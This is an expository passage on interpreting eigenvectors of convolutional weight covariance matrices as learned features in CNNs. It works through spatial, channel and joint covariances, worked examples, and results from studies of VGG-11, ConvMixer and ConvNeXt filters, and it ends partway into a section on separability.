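# Eigenvectors of Convolutional Weight Covariances as a Description of Learned Features

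## Convolutional weights and their covariance matrices

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from examples, most often to recognise what an image shows. It passes the image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a table of numbers called weights, which may contain many thousands of entries. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step. To summarise the table, researchers can compute a covariance matrix, which records how weights at different places vary together, and then find its eigenvectors. The leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the weights are strongest, and some researchers regard them as the features that the layer has learned.

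The approach took shape between 2022 and 2024. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, measured the covariances of trained weights to draw better starting weights for new networks. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, modelled a trained layer as a random sample from a distribution that its covariance describes. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, linked the covariance of a layer's weights to the directions in which a small change of input most changes the network's output. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, compared eigenvectors between networks trained on different images. These groups had different purposes and do not all mean the same thing by "feature",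 so the central question is in what sense an eigenvector of a weight covariance is a learned feature.

### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer takes in a stack of channels and outputs another stack, usually with a different number of channels, which the next layer takes in. After the first layer, the input channels no longer have familiar names like "red", and each is a grid of numbers that an earlier layer computed.

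A convolutional layer slides a small k by k grid of weights across each input channel. At each location, it multiplies every weight by the input number beneath it and adds up the products. For each output channel, the layer uses a separate grid for each input channel and sums the results across them. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) illustrates this with two input channels, three output channels and 3 by 3 grids. That layer needs six grids, or 54 weights, however large the image is, because it applies the same weights at every location.

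A spatial filter is a single k by k grid of weights that links one input channel to one output channel. A filter is the full set of spatial filters that produces one output channel. Usage varies in the literature. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter, for example, call a single grid a "filter" because they study depthwise convolutions, in which each grid acts on one channel and the results are not summed across channels.

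With $C_{\text{in}}$ input channels and $C_{\text{out}}$ output channels, the weights form a table of size $C_{\text{out}} \times C_{\text{in}} \times k \times k$. PyTorch's *Conv2d*, the convolutional layer of a standard programming library, stores them in exactly this shape. If $p$ runs over the $k^2$ positions in the grid, the output of channel $o$ at image location $u$ is

$$y_o(u) = b_o + \sum_{i=1}^{C_{\text{in}}} \sum_{p} W_{o,i,p}\, x_i(u+p),$$

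where $x_i$ is input channel $i$ and $b_o$ is a constant, the bias, which many analyses leave out. (Signal processing has another name for this operation, cross-correlation, and reserves "convolution" for a version with the grid flipped. As Dumoulin and Visin point out, the difference does not matter when the weights are learned.) A nonlinear function follows, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero.

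Flattening the grid structure makes the formula easier to handle. At any location, the filter covers an input patch of $C_{\text{in}}k^2$ numbers. We write these as a vector $x$, write each filter as a vector $w_o$ of the same length, and stack the filters as the rows of a matrix $W$. The layer's response at that location, excluding the bias, is then $Wx$.

One can also turn a convolution into a matrix by flattening the entire image, which gives a much larger matrix in which every filter appears once for each location. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) compared the two matrices for VGG-16, a well-known image classifier. For the classifier's second convolutional layer, the patch matrix has 64 singular values (a measure of strength, explained below) and the whole-image matrix has about 3.2 million. They also computed, from each matrix, a statistic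 that other researchers had proposed as a predictor of test accuracy. Across three families of classifiers, the patch version predicted accuracy considerably better. The work on weight covariances uses the patch matrix throughout.

### Covariance, eigenvectors and the missing mean

In ordinary statistics a covariance matrix describes a sample, such as the heights and weights of a group of people. Here the sample consists of weight vectors from a trained layer, and no images enter the calculation. For $n$ weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_n$ the weight covariance is their average outer product,

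$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} w_a w_a^{\top}.$$

The outer product $w w^{\top}$ is the matrix whose $(i,j)$ entry is $w_i w_j$. The entry $\Sigma_{ij}$ is therefore large and positive if $w_i$ and $w_j$ tend to be large together with the same sign, and negative if they tend to have opposite signs.

An eigenvector of $\Sigma$ is a vector $v$ whose direction the matrix leaves unchanged, so that $\Sigma v = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. If $v$ has length one, then

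$$\lambda = v^{\top}\Sigma v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} (w_a \cdot v)^2 .$$

The eigenvalue is the average squared overlap between $v$ and the weight vectors. The first eigenvector is the direction that maximizes this average, the second maximizes it among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, since $v$ and $-v$ give the same average. If two eigenvalues are equal, rotating their two eigenvectors within the plane they span gives an equally valid pair.

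Random initial weights provide a baseline for the covariance after training. PyTorch draws each weight independently and uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{C_{\text{in}}k^2}$ and $+1/\sqrt{C_{\text{in}}k^2}$. Each weight therefore has variance $1/(3C_{\text{in}}k^2)$ and is uncorrelated with the others, so the expected covariance before training is $1/(3C_{\text{in}}k^2)$ times the identity matrix. All eigenvalues of this matrix are equal, so it has no leading direction. Apart from chance fluctuations in a finite sample, any direction that stands out after training is a result of training.

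The formula above does not subtract the mean weight vector $\mu$, so strictly speaking it defines a matrix of second moments rather than a covariance. Guth and colleagues and Beaglehole and colleagues both say that their covariances are uncentred. The centred matrix equals $\Sigma - \mu\mu^{\top}$. The difference matters a good deal when the mean is large, because the first uncentred eigenvector then tends to point along the mean. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) shows this with a lower bound on the overlap between the two vectors.

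For filters the mean is usually small. The starting range is symmetric about zero, and Trockman and colleagues, who initialised new networks from the means and covariances of trained ones, found that setting the mean to zero changed performance little. Subtracting a larger mean can lose information. If every filter in a layer had become the same edge detector, the centred covariance would be zero and would not record the one thing the layer had learned. *Covariance matrix preparation for quantum principal component analysis* (2022) argues that leaving the mean in amounts to ordinary principal component analysis of a symmetrised sample. Here, that sample contains each weight vector and its negative.

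*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) does not follow this convention. It looks for shared directions in the weights of more than 1,200 models of various kinds and subtracts a mean, so its eigenvectors describe departures from an average set of weights and are not directly comparable with uncentred ones.

### Three covariances of one layer

A four-way table of weights can supply the sample of vectors in more than one way. The joint covariance takes whole filters:

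$$\Sigma_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{C_{\text{out}}}\sum_{o} w_o w_o^{\top} = \frac{1}{C_{\text{out}}}W^{\top}W .$$

Beaglehole and colleagues work with this matrix, up to the constant in front. The spatial covariance treats every spatial filter as a separate vector of $k^2$ numbers, regardless of the channels it connects:

$$\Sigma_{\text{space}}[p,q] = \frac{1}{C_{\text{out}}C_{\text{in}}}\sum_{o}\sum_{i} W_{o,i,p}\,W_{o,i,q}.$$

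Guth and Ménard use it for ordinary convolutional layers, following Trockman, Willmott and Kolter, who had used the same kind of matrix for depthwise ones. The channel covariance compares input channels:

$$\Sigma_{\text{chan}}[i,j] = \frac{1}{C_{\text{out}}k^2}\sum_{o}\sum_{p} W_{o,i,p}\,W_{o,j,p}.$$

Guth and Ménard compute the channel covariance in networks whose learned layers have 1 by 1 grids. Each filter then has one weight per input channel, so there is no need to average over positions.

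The matrices differ greatly in size, as the table shows for a layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels and 3 by 3 grids (73,728 weights in all).

| Weight covariance | Size in general | Size here | Vectors in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | $C_{\text{in}}k^2 \times C_{\text{in}}k^2$ | 576 × 576 | 128 filters |
| Spatial | $k^2 \times k^2$ | 9 × 9 | 8,192 spatial filters |
| Channel | $C_{\text{in}} \times C_{\text{in}}$ | 64 × 64 | 1,152, one per output channel and position |

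The spatial matrix is small and is computed from thousands of vectors, so it is easy to estimate and display. The joint matrix has more dimensions than there are filters, so at most 128 of its 576 eigenvalues can be nonzero.

The joint covariance $\Sigma_{\text{joint}}$ determines both the spatial and the channel covariance. It consists of blocks, one for each pair of input channels. The average of the diagonal blocks is the spatial covariance, and the trace of each block, divided by $k^2$, is the corresponding entry of the channel covariance. The two smaller matrices are not enough to recover $\Sigma_{\text{joint}}$, because averaging discards the pairing between channels and positions. Kaushik and colleagues note the same limit in their own method, in which separate decompositions along each axis of a weight table recover the leading directions of the full covariance only if the table has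 some extra structure.

### An example by hand

Two filters, two input channels and two positions are enough to show how the three matrices can differ. Let the positions lie side by side, so that each spatial filter is a pair of numbers. Filter 1 holds (1, −1) on channel 1 and zeros on channel 2. Filter 2 holds zeros on channel 1 and (1, −1) on channel 2. Flattened, with channel 1 first,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

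Each filter subtracts the right-hand number from the left-hand one in its own channel, which makes it a primitive edge detector.

For the spatial covariance there are four spatial filters, two equal to (1, −1) and two equal to zero. Their average outer product is

$$\Sigma_{\text{space}} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot 2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

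Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) returns (1, −1), so the difference between neighbours is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Multiplying it by (1, 1) returns zero, so the layer has no weight on the sum, and the difference is its only strong spatial direction.

For the channel covariance, take the pair of weights on channels 1 and 2 for each filter at each position. The four pairs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their average outer product is

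$$\Sigma_{\text{chan}} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix},$$

a multiple of the identity. Both eigenvalues equal ½, and every direction in channel space is as good an eigenvector as every other. A person who looked only at this matrix could not tell the layer from one with random weights, although its spatial structure is perfectly regular.

The joint covariance has eigenvalues 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two filters, scaled to length one, are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, but so is any linear combination of them of length one.

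In this example, the mean of the four spatial filters is (½, −½). Centring the filters by subtracting this mean would keep the same leading direction but halve its eigenvalue. If filter 2 held (−1, 1) instead, the uncentred matrix would be the same, but the mean would be zero and centring would change nothing.

### The link to singular vectors

The eigenvectors of the joint covariance have a second description, which explains why they bear on what the layer does. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition $W = USV^{\top}$. The columns of $U$ (the left singular vectors) are at right angles to one another and have length one, as are the columns of $V$ (the right singular vectors), and $S$ is zero except for non-negative numbers $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ on its diagonal, the singular values. Since $U^{\top}U$ is the identity,

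$$W^{\top}W = V S^{\top} U^{\top} U S V^{\top} = V\,(S^{\top}S)\,V^{\top}.$$

The right singular vectors of $W$ are therefore the eigenvectors of $W^{\top}W$, with eigenvalues $s_r^2$. Dividing $W^{\top}W$ by $C_{\text{out}}$ rescales the eigenvalues but doesn't change the eigenvectors. In the example, both nonzero singular values are $\sqrt2$, so dividing $s_r^2 = 2$ by $C_{\text{out}} = 2$ gives the joint eigenvalue of 1 found above.

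Applied to a patch $x$, the decomposition reads

$$Wx = \sum_r s_r\,(v_r\cdot x)\,u_r .$$

The layer measures how much of each direction $v_r$ the patch contains, multiplies that amount by $s_r$, and distributes the result over the output channels according to $u_r$. A patch that contains nothing in the directions with large $s_r$ produces almost no response in any channel. Praggastis and colleagues infer from this that the right singular vectors with the largest singular values are the features most important to the network.

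The covariance keeps $V$ and $S$ but drops $U$. Beaglehole and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that $U$ only rotates or reflects the output. In the small example, one could replace the two filters with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Each filter would then draw on both channels, but $W^{\top}W$ would not change. Whether such a rotation is harmless depends on the operations that follow, because the ReLU acts on each output channel separately.

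### Weights and activations

Weight covariances are easy to confuse with activation covariances, which are also common in the study of neural networks. Activations are the numbers a network computes when it processes an image. Their covariance is an average over images and locations, whereas a weight covariance is an average over filters. Guth and Ménard use "representation" for the way a network's activations express an image and "encoding" for the way its weights record a training set. Running a trained network on a new set of photographs changes its activation covariance, but only retraining can change its weight covariance.

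The activation covariance of the patches entering a layer, $\Sigma_x = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$, has the same size as the joint weight covariance. The squared response, averaged over output channels and patches, equals the trace of $\Sigma_{\text{joint}}\Sigma_x$. A large weight eigenvalue therefore guarantees a strong response only if the patches have a substantial component along its eigenvector. In most photographs neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so the strongest direction in two-pixel patches is the sum (1, 1), to which the example layer does not respond. On perfectly uniform images the layer would output zero everywhere, although its spatial eigenvector would be unchanged.

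Guth and colleagues found, in networks trained on the small images of the CIFAR-10 collection, that the leading directions of a layer's input activations nearly span the leading weight eigenvectors, more so in early layers than in late ones. But in two networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, the activation eigenvalues fell off slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. The leading weight eigenvalues fell off exponentially, so the weights respond strongly to only a small part of the variation in their input.

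### Eigenvectors and single channels as features

The more familiar way to study a convolutional network is to inspect one channel at a time. A researcher collects or generates images that produce a large response in the channel, then tries to name what they have in common. Here a feature is whatever a channel responds to, ideally something with a name, such as a wheel or an eye.

Guth and colleagues interpret the eigenvectors of a layer's weight covariance, rather than its individual filters, as the learned features. Training the same network twice from different random starting weights produces different filters. Under their strongest hypothesis, the Gaussian rainbow model, a layer's filters are independent random draws from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, which its covariance matrix specifies completely. In this model, training determines the covariance but not the individual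 filters. The argument depends on the model, which they found to hold approximately in one restricted kind of network, and some researchers maintain that single channels are meaningful in their own right.

In Beaglehole and colleagues' account, a direction is a feature because the network's output is sensitive to it, and training amplifies the weights along it. This account needs no assumption about random draws. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) has since offered an alternative to the broader hypothesis behind it. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter make the most modest use of the covariance matrices, treating them as a good way to initialize weights, whatever their eigenvectors may mean.

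None of these uses requires an eigenvector to correspond to anything a person would recognise. A spatial eigenvector can be drawn as a small picture, and (1, −1) is clearly an edge. A channel eigenvector is harder to interpret because it is a list of coefficients on channels that mostly have no names. Guth and Ménard found that channel eigenvectors were similar across networks trained on different image collections, but they did not try to characterise them one by one.

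## What the spatial eigenvectors look like

Guth and Ménard printed the eigenvectors of the spatial covariance as small pictures and compared them by eye for VGG-11, an image classifier with eight convolutional layers. They removed the biases and the learned parameters of batch normalisation (a step that gives every channel a standard mean and spread), which barely changed the network's accuracy. They began with 7 by 7 grids, in which patterns are easier to recognise than in VGG-11's usual 3 by 3 grids, and trained the network on ImageNet.

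The individual spatial filters of this network are smooth and fairly similar, but they have no obvious common set of shapes. The eigenvectors are more orderly, with the same few patterns appearing in every layer from the second on.

The simplest spatial eigenvector is a rounded blob, strongest in the middle and fading towards the edges. Two more each have a positive lobe and a negative lobe. Side-by-side lobes measure how an input channel changes from left to right, and lobes stacked vertically measure how it changes from top to bottom. Both patterns are smoother versions of the two-pixel edge detector (1, −1). Other eigenvectors change sign more often, with three parallel bands, four lobes in a chessboard pattern of signs, or a spot inside a ring of the opposite sign. These shapes resemble a Gaussian (a bell-shaped bump) and its first and second derivatives.

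The layers differ mainly in their eigenvalues, that is, in how much weight they put on each pattern. A layer with a dominant blob mostly averages its input over neighbouring positions, while a layer with larger eigenvalues for the two-lobed patterns does more edge detection. The patterns change little between layers, apart from becoming slightly wider with depth. Two patterns occasionally swap places in the ranking when their eigenvalues are close. These swaps mean little, because small chance differences in the weights then determine the order and can also blend the two patterns.

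The same patterns were recognisable at a smaller size in 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 grids. They also appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and a copy of ImageNet shrunk to the same 32 by 32 pixels, but there they were noisier and covered slightly less of the grid.

Guth and Ménard also trained a network on ImageNet with random labels, so that a photograph of a dog might be labelled a teapot. Such a network can only memorise its training set, yet the same eigenvectors appeared, slightly distorted. The distortion need not come from the labels, because for this run Guth and Ménard also switched off data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the images), removed batch normalisation, raised the learning rate and doubled the training time. The spatial patterns do not depend on correct labels, so they cannot be features of particular kinds of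 object.

The first layer's eigenvectors do not belong to the common set. This layer is the only one that works on raw pixels, and training partly offsets the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. Its covariance is also computed from far fewer filters. In VGG-11, the first layer has 192 spatial filters (64 output channels times three input colours), while the second has 8,192.

Guth and Ménard compute similarity scores for channel eigenvectors but not for spatial ones, so all these comparisons are made by eye, though the patterns are easy to judge to be the same.

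### Drawing new filters from a trained covariance

Trockman and colleagues had already examined this kind of matrix in depthwise layers, which leave the mixing of channels to separate 1 by 1 layers. They used ConvMixer and ConvNeXt, two early-2020s designs with large grids, typically 9 by 9 and 7 by 7. They looked at the covariance block by block and did not compute eigenvectors. Row $p$ of the matrix gives the covariance of the weight at position $p$ with each of the $k^2$ weights, so it can be drawn as a k by k grid.

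Each of these grids has a positive spot at position $p$, which means a weight tends to have the same sign as its neighbours. Many also have a negative spot that stays in the centre whatever $p$ is. The covariances are often larger near the middle of the filter. The spots are narrow in early layers and widen with depth, consistent with the widening in VGG-11. In a ConvMixer trained on ImageNet, the later layers also had a finer checkerboard texture.

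If the covariance captures what matters about the filters, random filters with the same covariance should work about as well as the trained ones. To test this, Trockman and colleagues trained a reference network, computed the mean and covariance of the filters in each layer, and drew new filters from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. They put the new filters into an untrained network and trained it, either updating the filters along with the other weights or keeping them frozen. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ConvMixer with eight depthwise layers of 256 filters each, after 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The covariance in the last row comes from a formula explained in the next part.

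| Starting filters | 3×3 trained | 3×3 frozen | 9×9 trained | 9×9 frozen | 15×15 trained | 15×15 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random weights | 93.1 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| Drawn from the covariance of an equal network | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 89.9 |
| Drawn from the covariance of a network one eighth as wide | 92.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 90.6 |
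| Copied from a trained network | 93.0 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Drawn from the formula | 92.8 | 92.1 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 93.0 |

When the filters train for this long, a trained covariance gives little or no advantage over independent random weights. After only 20 epochs, there was a small advantage for large grids. Frozen filters are a better test because training can't change them. With 9 by 9 grids, copying the trained filters adds 2.0 points to the accuracy of frozen random ones, and drawing filters from the covariance of an equivalent network adds 1.3. With 15 by 15 grids, the gains are 3.3 and 2.3. The covariance alone therefore gives about two thirds of the benefit of trained filters.

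A narrower reference network does better still. A network with 32 filters per layer supplied covariances for one with 256, and with frozen 9 by 9 grids the result matched copying. A covariance from 32 filters can have at most 32 nonzero eigenvalues out of 81, so the new filters lay in a small part of the available space, but this did not hurt the result. Shallower reference networks also worked. Trockman and colleagues interpolated between the matrices of successive layers to get the number they needed, and for a ConvMixer with 32 depthwise layers the best covariances came from one with eight. They suggest that the best covariances for this purpose may depend little on the network that receives them.

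They also tried replacing each covariance with a simpler one of the form $A \otimes A$, where $A$ is a k by k matrix that describes how weights covary along a single row or column. For a 9 by 9 grid, this reduces the number of independent entries from 3,321 to at most 81, and accuracy rose slightly.

### A covariance from a formula

The regularities in the blocks suggested that one could write down a covariance without training a reference network at all. Trockman and colleagues start from a Gaussian bump $z(p) = \exp(-|p|^2/2\sigma)$, where $p$ is a position measured from the centre of the grid. Their construction simplifies to

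$$\Sigma[p,q] = \tfrac12\Big[\big(z(p)+z(q)\big)\,z(p-q) \;-\; z(p)\,z(q)\Big].$$

For a fixed $p$, the term $z(p-q)$ is a copy of the bump shifted to $p$, and it makes neighbouring weights covary. The factor $z(p)+z(q)$ concentrates the variance near the centre. The subtracted product produces the negative spot in the centre and reduces the variance along the blob. Differences between positions wrap around at the edges of the grid. The resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which a covariance matrix cannot, so a final step replaces it with a nearby matrix that has none.

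The width $\sigma$ grows with depth as a quadratic function, with three parameters for the whole network. For the CIFAR-10 networks in the table, $\sigma$ runs from 0.08 in the first depthwise layer, where the bump is hardly wider than one position, to 1.9 in the last. The parameters came from inspecting trained covariances and running a small search.

The formula did better than the covariances it is modeled on when the filters were large. Frozen 9 by 9 and 15 by 15 filters drawn from it reached 93.0%, more than trained filters that started from independent random weights. On ImageNet, a ConvNeXt-Tiny trained for 50 epochs reached 64.2% with frozen random filters, 75.2% with frozen filters from the formula and 76.0% with ordinary trained filters. Training filters that started from the formula gave 77.1%. After 150 epochs, their advantage over ordinary trained filters had shrunk to 0.1 points,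 and the smaller ConvNeXt-Atto lost accuracy when its filters started from the formula.

The formula does not help with 3 by 3 grids, and Trockman and colleagues believe that such small filters have a fundamentally different structure. That is hard to reconcile with VGG-11, where the 3 by 3 eigenvectors look like shrunken versions of the 7 by 7 ones. The formula may fail partly because it wraps around the edges of the grid. On a grid three positions wide, this makes the left and right columns neighbours, so the formula gives them the same sign, but a left-to-right edge detector needs them to have opposite signs. There is also less room for improvement, since frozen random 3 by 3 filters come within 0.7 points of trained ones in the table.

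### Recurring filters in depthwise networks

*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025) supports the recurrence with a different kind of evidence, from moving frozen filters between networks. It proposes that depthwise filters tend towards general sets that do not depend on the dataset, task or architecture. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny on the man-made objects in ImageNet, moved its depthwise filters to a new network, and trained that network's other weights on the natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a network that had learned its own filters. It was again 86.9% when they used only the filters of the first three layers, repeated through the rest of the network, and 86.2% when they shuffled the filters at random between layers. This small drop is consistent with layers sharing their patterns and differing mainly in how much they use each one, as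 in VGG-11.

The number of images used to learn the filters mattered more than what the images showed. A small ConvNeXt classifying cat and dog breeds reached 52.4% with frozen filters learned from the same pet photographs, and 11.5 points more with filters learned from a much larger set of hand-drawn sketches.

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) made the stronger claim that eight patterns are enough. They collected 7 by 7 filters from many trained networks, subtracted each filter's average and scaled the result to length one. They then trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) to describe each filter by a single number between 0 and 1. They sampled 50 candidate patterns from that range and repeatedly removed the one whose removal least harmed the performance of a trained ConvNeXt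 V2 Tiny. Accuracy stayed fairly steady until about eight were left, and a second search around the best candidates produced the final set. Four of the eight are off-centre differences between neighbouring positions, two are first derivatives of a Gaussian, one is a spot with a weak surround of the opposite sign, and one is a narrow Gaussian blob.

They then replaced every filter $f$ in a trained network with $af' + b$, where $f'$ is the closest of the eight patterns and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to $f$. Without any further training, the accuracy of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny on ImageNet fell from 83.0% to 76.7%. The largest model, with almost 50,000 filters, fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. HorNet Tiny, which has a different design and wasn't used to find the eight patterns, fell from 82.3% to 76.0%. With eight random patterns instead, the ConvNeXt models scored about 0.1%, no better than guessing.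 This is a limited control, because a random 7 by 7 grid is not smooth and would match any smooth filter poorly. Eight random but smooth patterns would have been a harder test.

These patterns closely resemble the filters of scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how to analyse images at different degrees of blur. In this theory, the Gaussian and its derivatives follow from a few requirements, such as treating all directions alike, as the natural filters for the first stage of vision. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) measured how well the eight fit. The two larger edge detectors are about twice as spread out (in variance) along the direction of change as across it, as a Gaussian derivative should be. The off-centre filters sit 0.56 to 0.69 grid steps from the middle, compared with the half step expected of a difference between neighbouring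 grid points. All eight line up with the grid's horizontal and vertical axes.

Lindeberg and colleagues then put idealised versions of the eight into ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. In a trained network with no further adjustment, the best versions gave 65.7% accuracy, well below the 76.7% of the eight learned patterns. When the other weights were trained around the frozen idealised filters, accuracy reached 82.5%, against 82.8% for the ordinary network. The finer details of shape evidently matter mostly to a network that has already adapted to them.

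None of these studies computes eigenvectors, so they support the pattern in VGG-11 only indirectly, and what a clustering finds can differ from what a covariance contains. Take three positions in a row, and let half the filters be (0, −1, 1) and half (−1, 1, 0), which are off-centre differences like four of the eight. Their covariance is

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

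and its two leading eigenvectors are (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalue 3/2, and (1, 0, −1), with eigenvalue 1/2. The first is a second derivative and the other a centred first derivative, and not one filter in the layer has either shape. The eigenvectors describe the space that the filters fill and their average strength in each direction. They do not list the filters. Lindeberg and colleagues give a related warning about the eight patterns. Combinations of them can produce edge detectors at any angle, but a depthwise network applies each filter to a different channel and never adds the filters together, so this is a statement about the whole population and not about any single filter.

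The covariance also does not show whether filters align with the axes. If half the filters measure horizontal change and half measure vertical change, their covariance is the same as that of edge detectors spread evenly over all angles.

### How much smoothness and symmetry explain

Patterns that recur across datasets, labels and architectures might reflect something universal about vision. They might also follow from very general properties of the weights. A small example shows how little it takes to produce them. Suppose that the weights at three positions in a row have the covariance

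$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & \tfrac12 \\ 1 & \tfrac32 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The numbers were chosen only to give locality (the middle weight varies most), smoothness (neighbours covary more than the two ends do) and symmetry (reversing the order changes nothing). The eigenvectors are a blob, $(1, \sqrt2, 1)$, with eigenvalue about 2.91; a first derivative, $(1, 0, -1)$, with eigenvalue about 0.50; and a second derivative, $(1, -\sqrt2, 1)$, with eigenvalue about 0.09.

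Suppose the covariance on a 3 by 3 grid is $A \otimes A$, the simplified form that worked for ConvMixer. Every eigenvector is then a vertical pattern multiplied by a horizontal one, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. The blob has the largest eigenvalue, 8.49. The horizontal and vertical first derivatives tie at 1.46, and three second-derivative patterns tie at 0.25. The remaining three eigenvalues are below 0.05. These patterns are much like the set that recurs in VGG-11. The ties also suggest why the patterns' order varies there, since slight differences between networks would be enough to break the ties in different ways.

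Larger grids behave similarly. If the typical size of the weights falls off as a Gaussian with distance from the center, and the correlation between two weights falls off as a Gaussian with the distance between them, the eigenvectors are close to a Gaussian and its derivatives. If the correlation depends only on distance and the weights have the same typical size at every position, the eigenvectors are close to waves, with the lowest frequencies first.

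A 3 by 3 grid leaves especially little room for other patterns. Its nine perpendicular eigenvectors always span the whole space, so only their orientation and ranking can recur. Fixing nine perpendicular directions takes 36 angles. If reflecting the grid or turning it by 90 degrees leaves the covariance unchanged, only four of those angles remain free, ignoring the arbitrary rotation within pairs of eigenvectors that have equal eigenvalues. Two of the eigenvectors are then fixed, whatever the network has learned. One alternates in sign around the four corners, and the other gives the left and right neighbours of the centre the opposite sign to those above and below. On a 7 by 7 grid, the same symmetry leaves 144 of 1,176 angles free, so the recurrence there is better evidence that training itself favours these patterns.

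Networks with 3 by 3 filters can share the same directions but use them to different degrees. *CNN Filter DB* (2022) took 3 by 3 filters from a large collection of trained networks, divided each filter by its largest weight, and then applied principal component analysis. The distribution of filters along the components differed between groups of networks. In one network that the study followed through training, the filters stayed spread out along the leading components but lost their spread along the minor ones.

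The symmetry plausibly comes from showing the network mirrored images as often as the originals during training, which gives a filter and its mirror image the same chance of appearing. The initial weights are independent of their neighbours, so training must have introduced the smoothness, and the statistics of images are an obvious source.

In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) study contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of one image and different outputs for different images. If the statistics of the images are the same everywhere in the frame, the eigenvectors of the pixel covariance are approximately waves. Torralba and Weiss prove that waves are then also optimal filters for the first layer of a simple convolutional network, for a range of alterations. Their trained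 networks learned wave-like filters from photographs, and also from artificial images with no recognisable objects, such as fractal noise and piles of random overlapping shapes. The set of images affects which frequencies are most useful.

This result covers only the first layer, the one that does not fit the common set in VGG-11, so it is only suggestive for deeper layers. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) offers a hint about those. It builds a convolutional network layer by layer from the leading eigenvectors of matrices computed from data, and several of the later filters resemble simple difference and second-derivative patterns. A direct test would be to train a deep network on images with no correlation between pixels and check whether the eigenvectors are still smooth. Random labels rule out object categories as the cause but not image statistics, because the collections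 that Guth and Ménard compared all consist of photographs.

One can still estimate how much the learned details contribute to accuracy. The formula of Trockman and colleagues includes locality, smoothness, symmetry and a width that grows with depth, but it uses no images. In the following ImageNet experiments, the filters stayed frozen while the other weights trained for 50 epochs. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

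| Network | Independent random | From the formula | From a trained covariance | Copied from a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer, 12 layers | 60.5 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.1 |
| ConvMixer, 24 layers | 62.5 | 66.6 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 51.4 | 64.5 | 66.7 | 67.3 |

The formula accounts for between two thirds and about four fifths of the improvement from random to copied filters. A trained covariance adds another 0.7 to 2.2 points, which is roughly the value of what the matrix has learned beyond the general properties. The formula also involves some learning, because its three parameters came from a search for good accuracy. With frozen filters on CIFAR-10, a trained covariance did slightly better than the formula for 3 by 3 grids and worse for 9 by 9 and 15 by 15 grids.

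Some of the learned part shows up as departures from symmetry. When Lindeberg and colleagues matched each of the 6,624 filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to the nearest of their eight idealised patterns, 4,176 were closest to the blob. Of the two larger edge detectors, the one for vertical change matched 705 filters and the one for horizontal change only 154. Full symmetry would make these two counts roughly equal. Small differences in shape between the two patterns may explain part of the gap, but photographs also lack this symmetry, since they have horizons, with ground below and sky above.

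## Treating space and channels separately

The spatial and channel covariances do not in general determine the joint covariance, because they do not record which patterns a layer uses on which channels. Guth and Ménard nevertheless conclude from their experiments that one can consider space and channels separately. Doing so would lose no covariance information if the joint covariance were a Kronecker product of a channel matrix and a spatial matrix.

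### The separability assumption

The Kronecker product $A \otimes B$ replaces each entry $A_{ij}$ of the first matrix with the block $A_{ij}B$. With two channels and two positions, for example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A \otimes B = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -3 & 2 & -1 \\ -3 & 6 & -1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 & 6 & -3 \\ -1 & 2 & -3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

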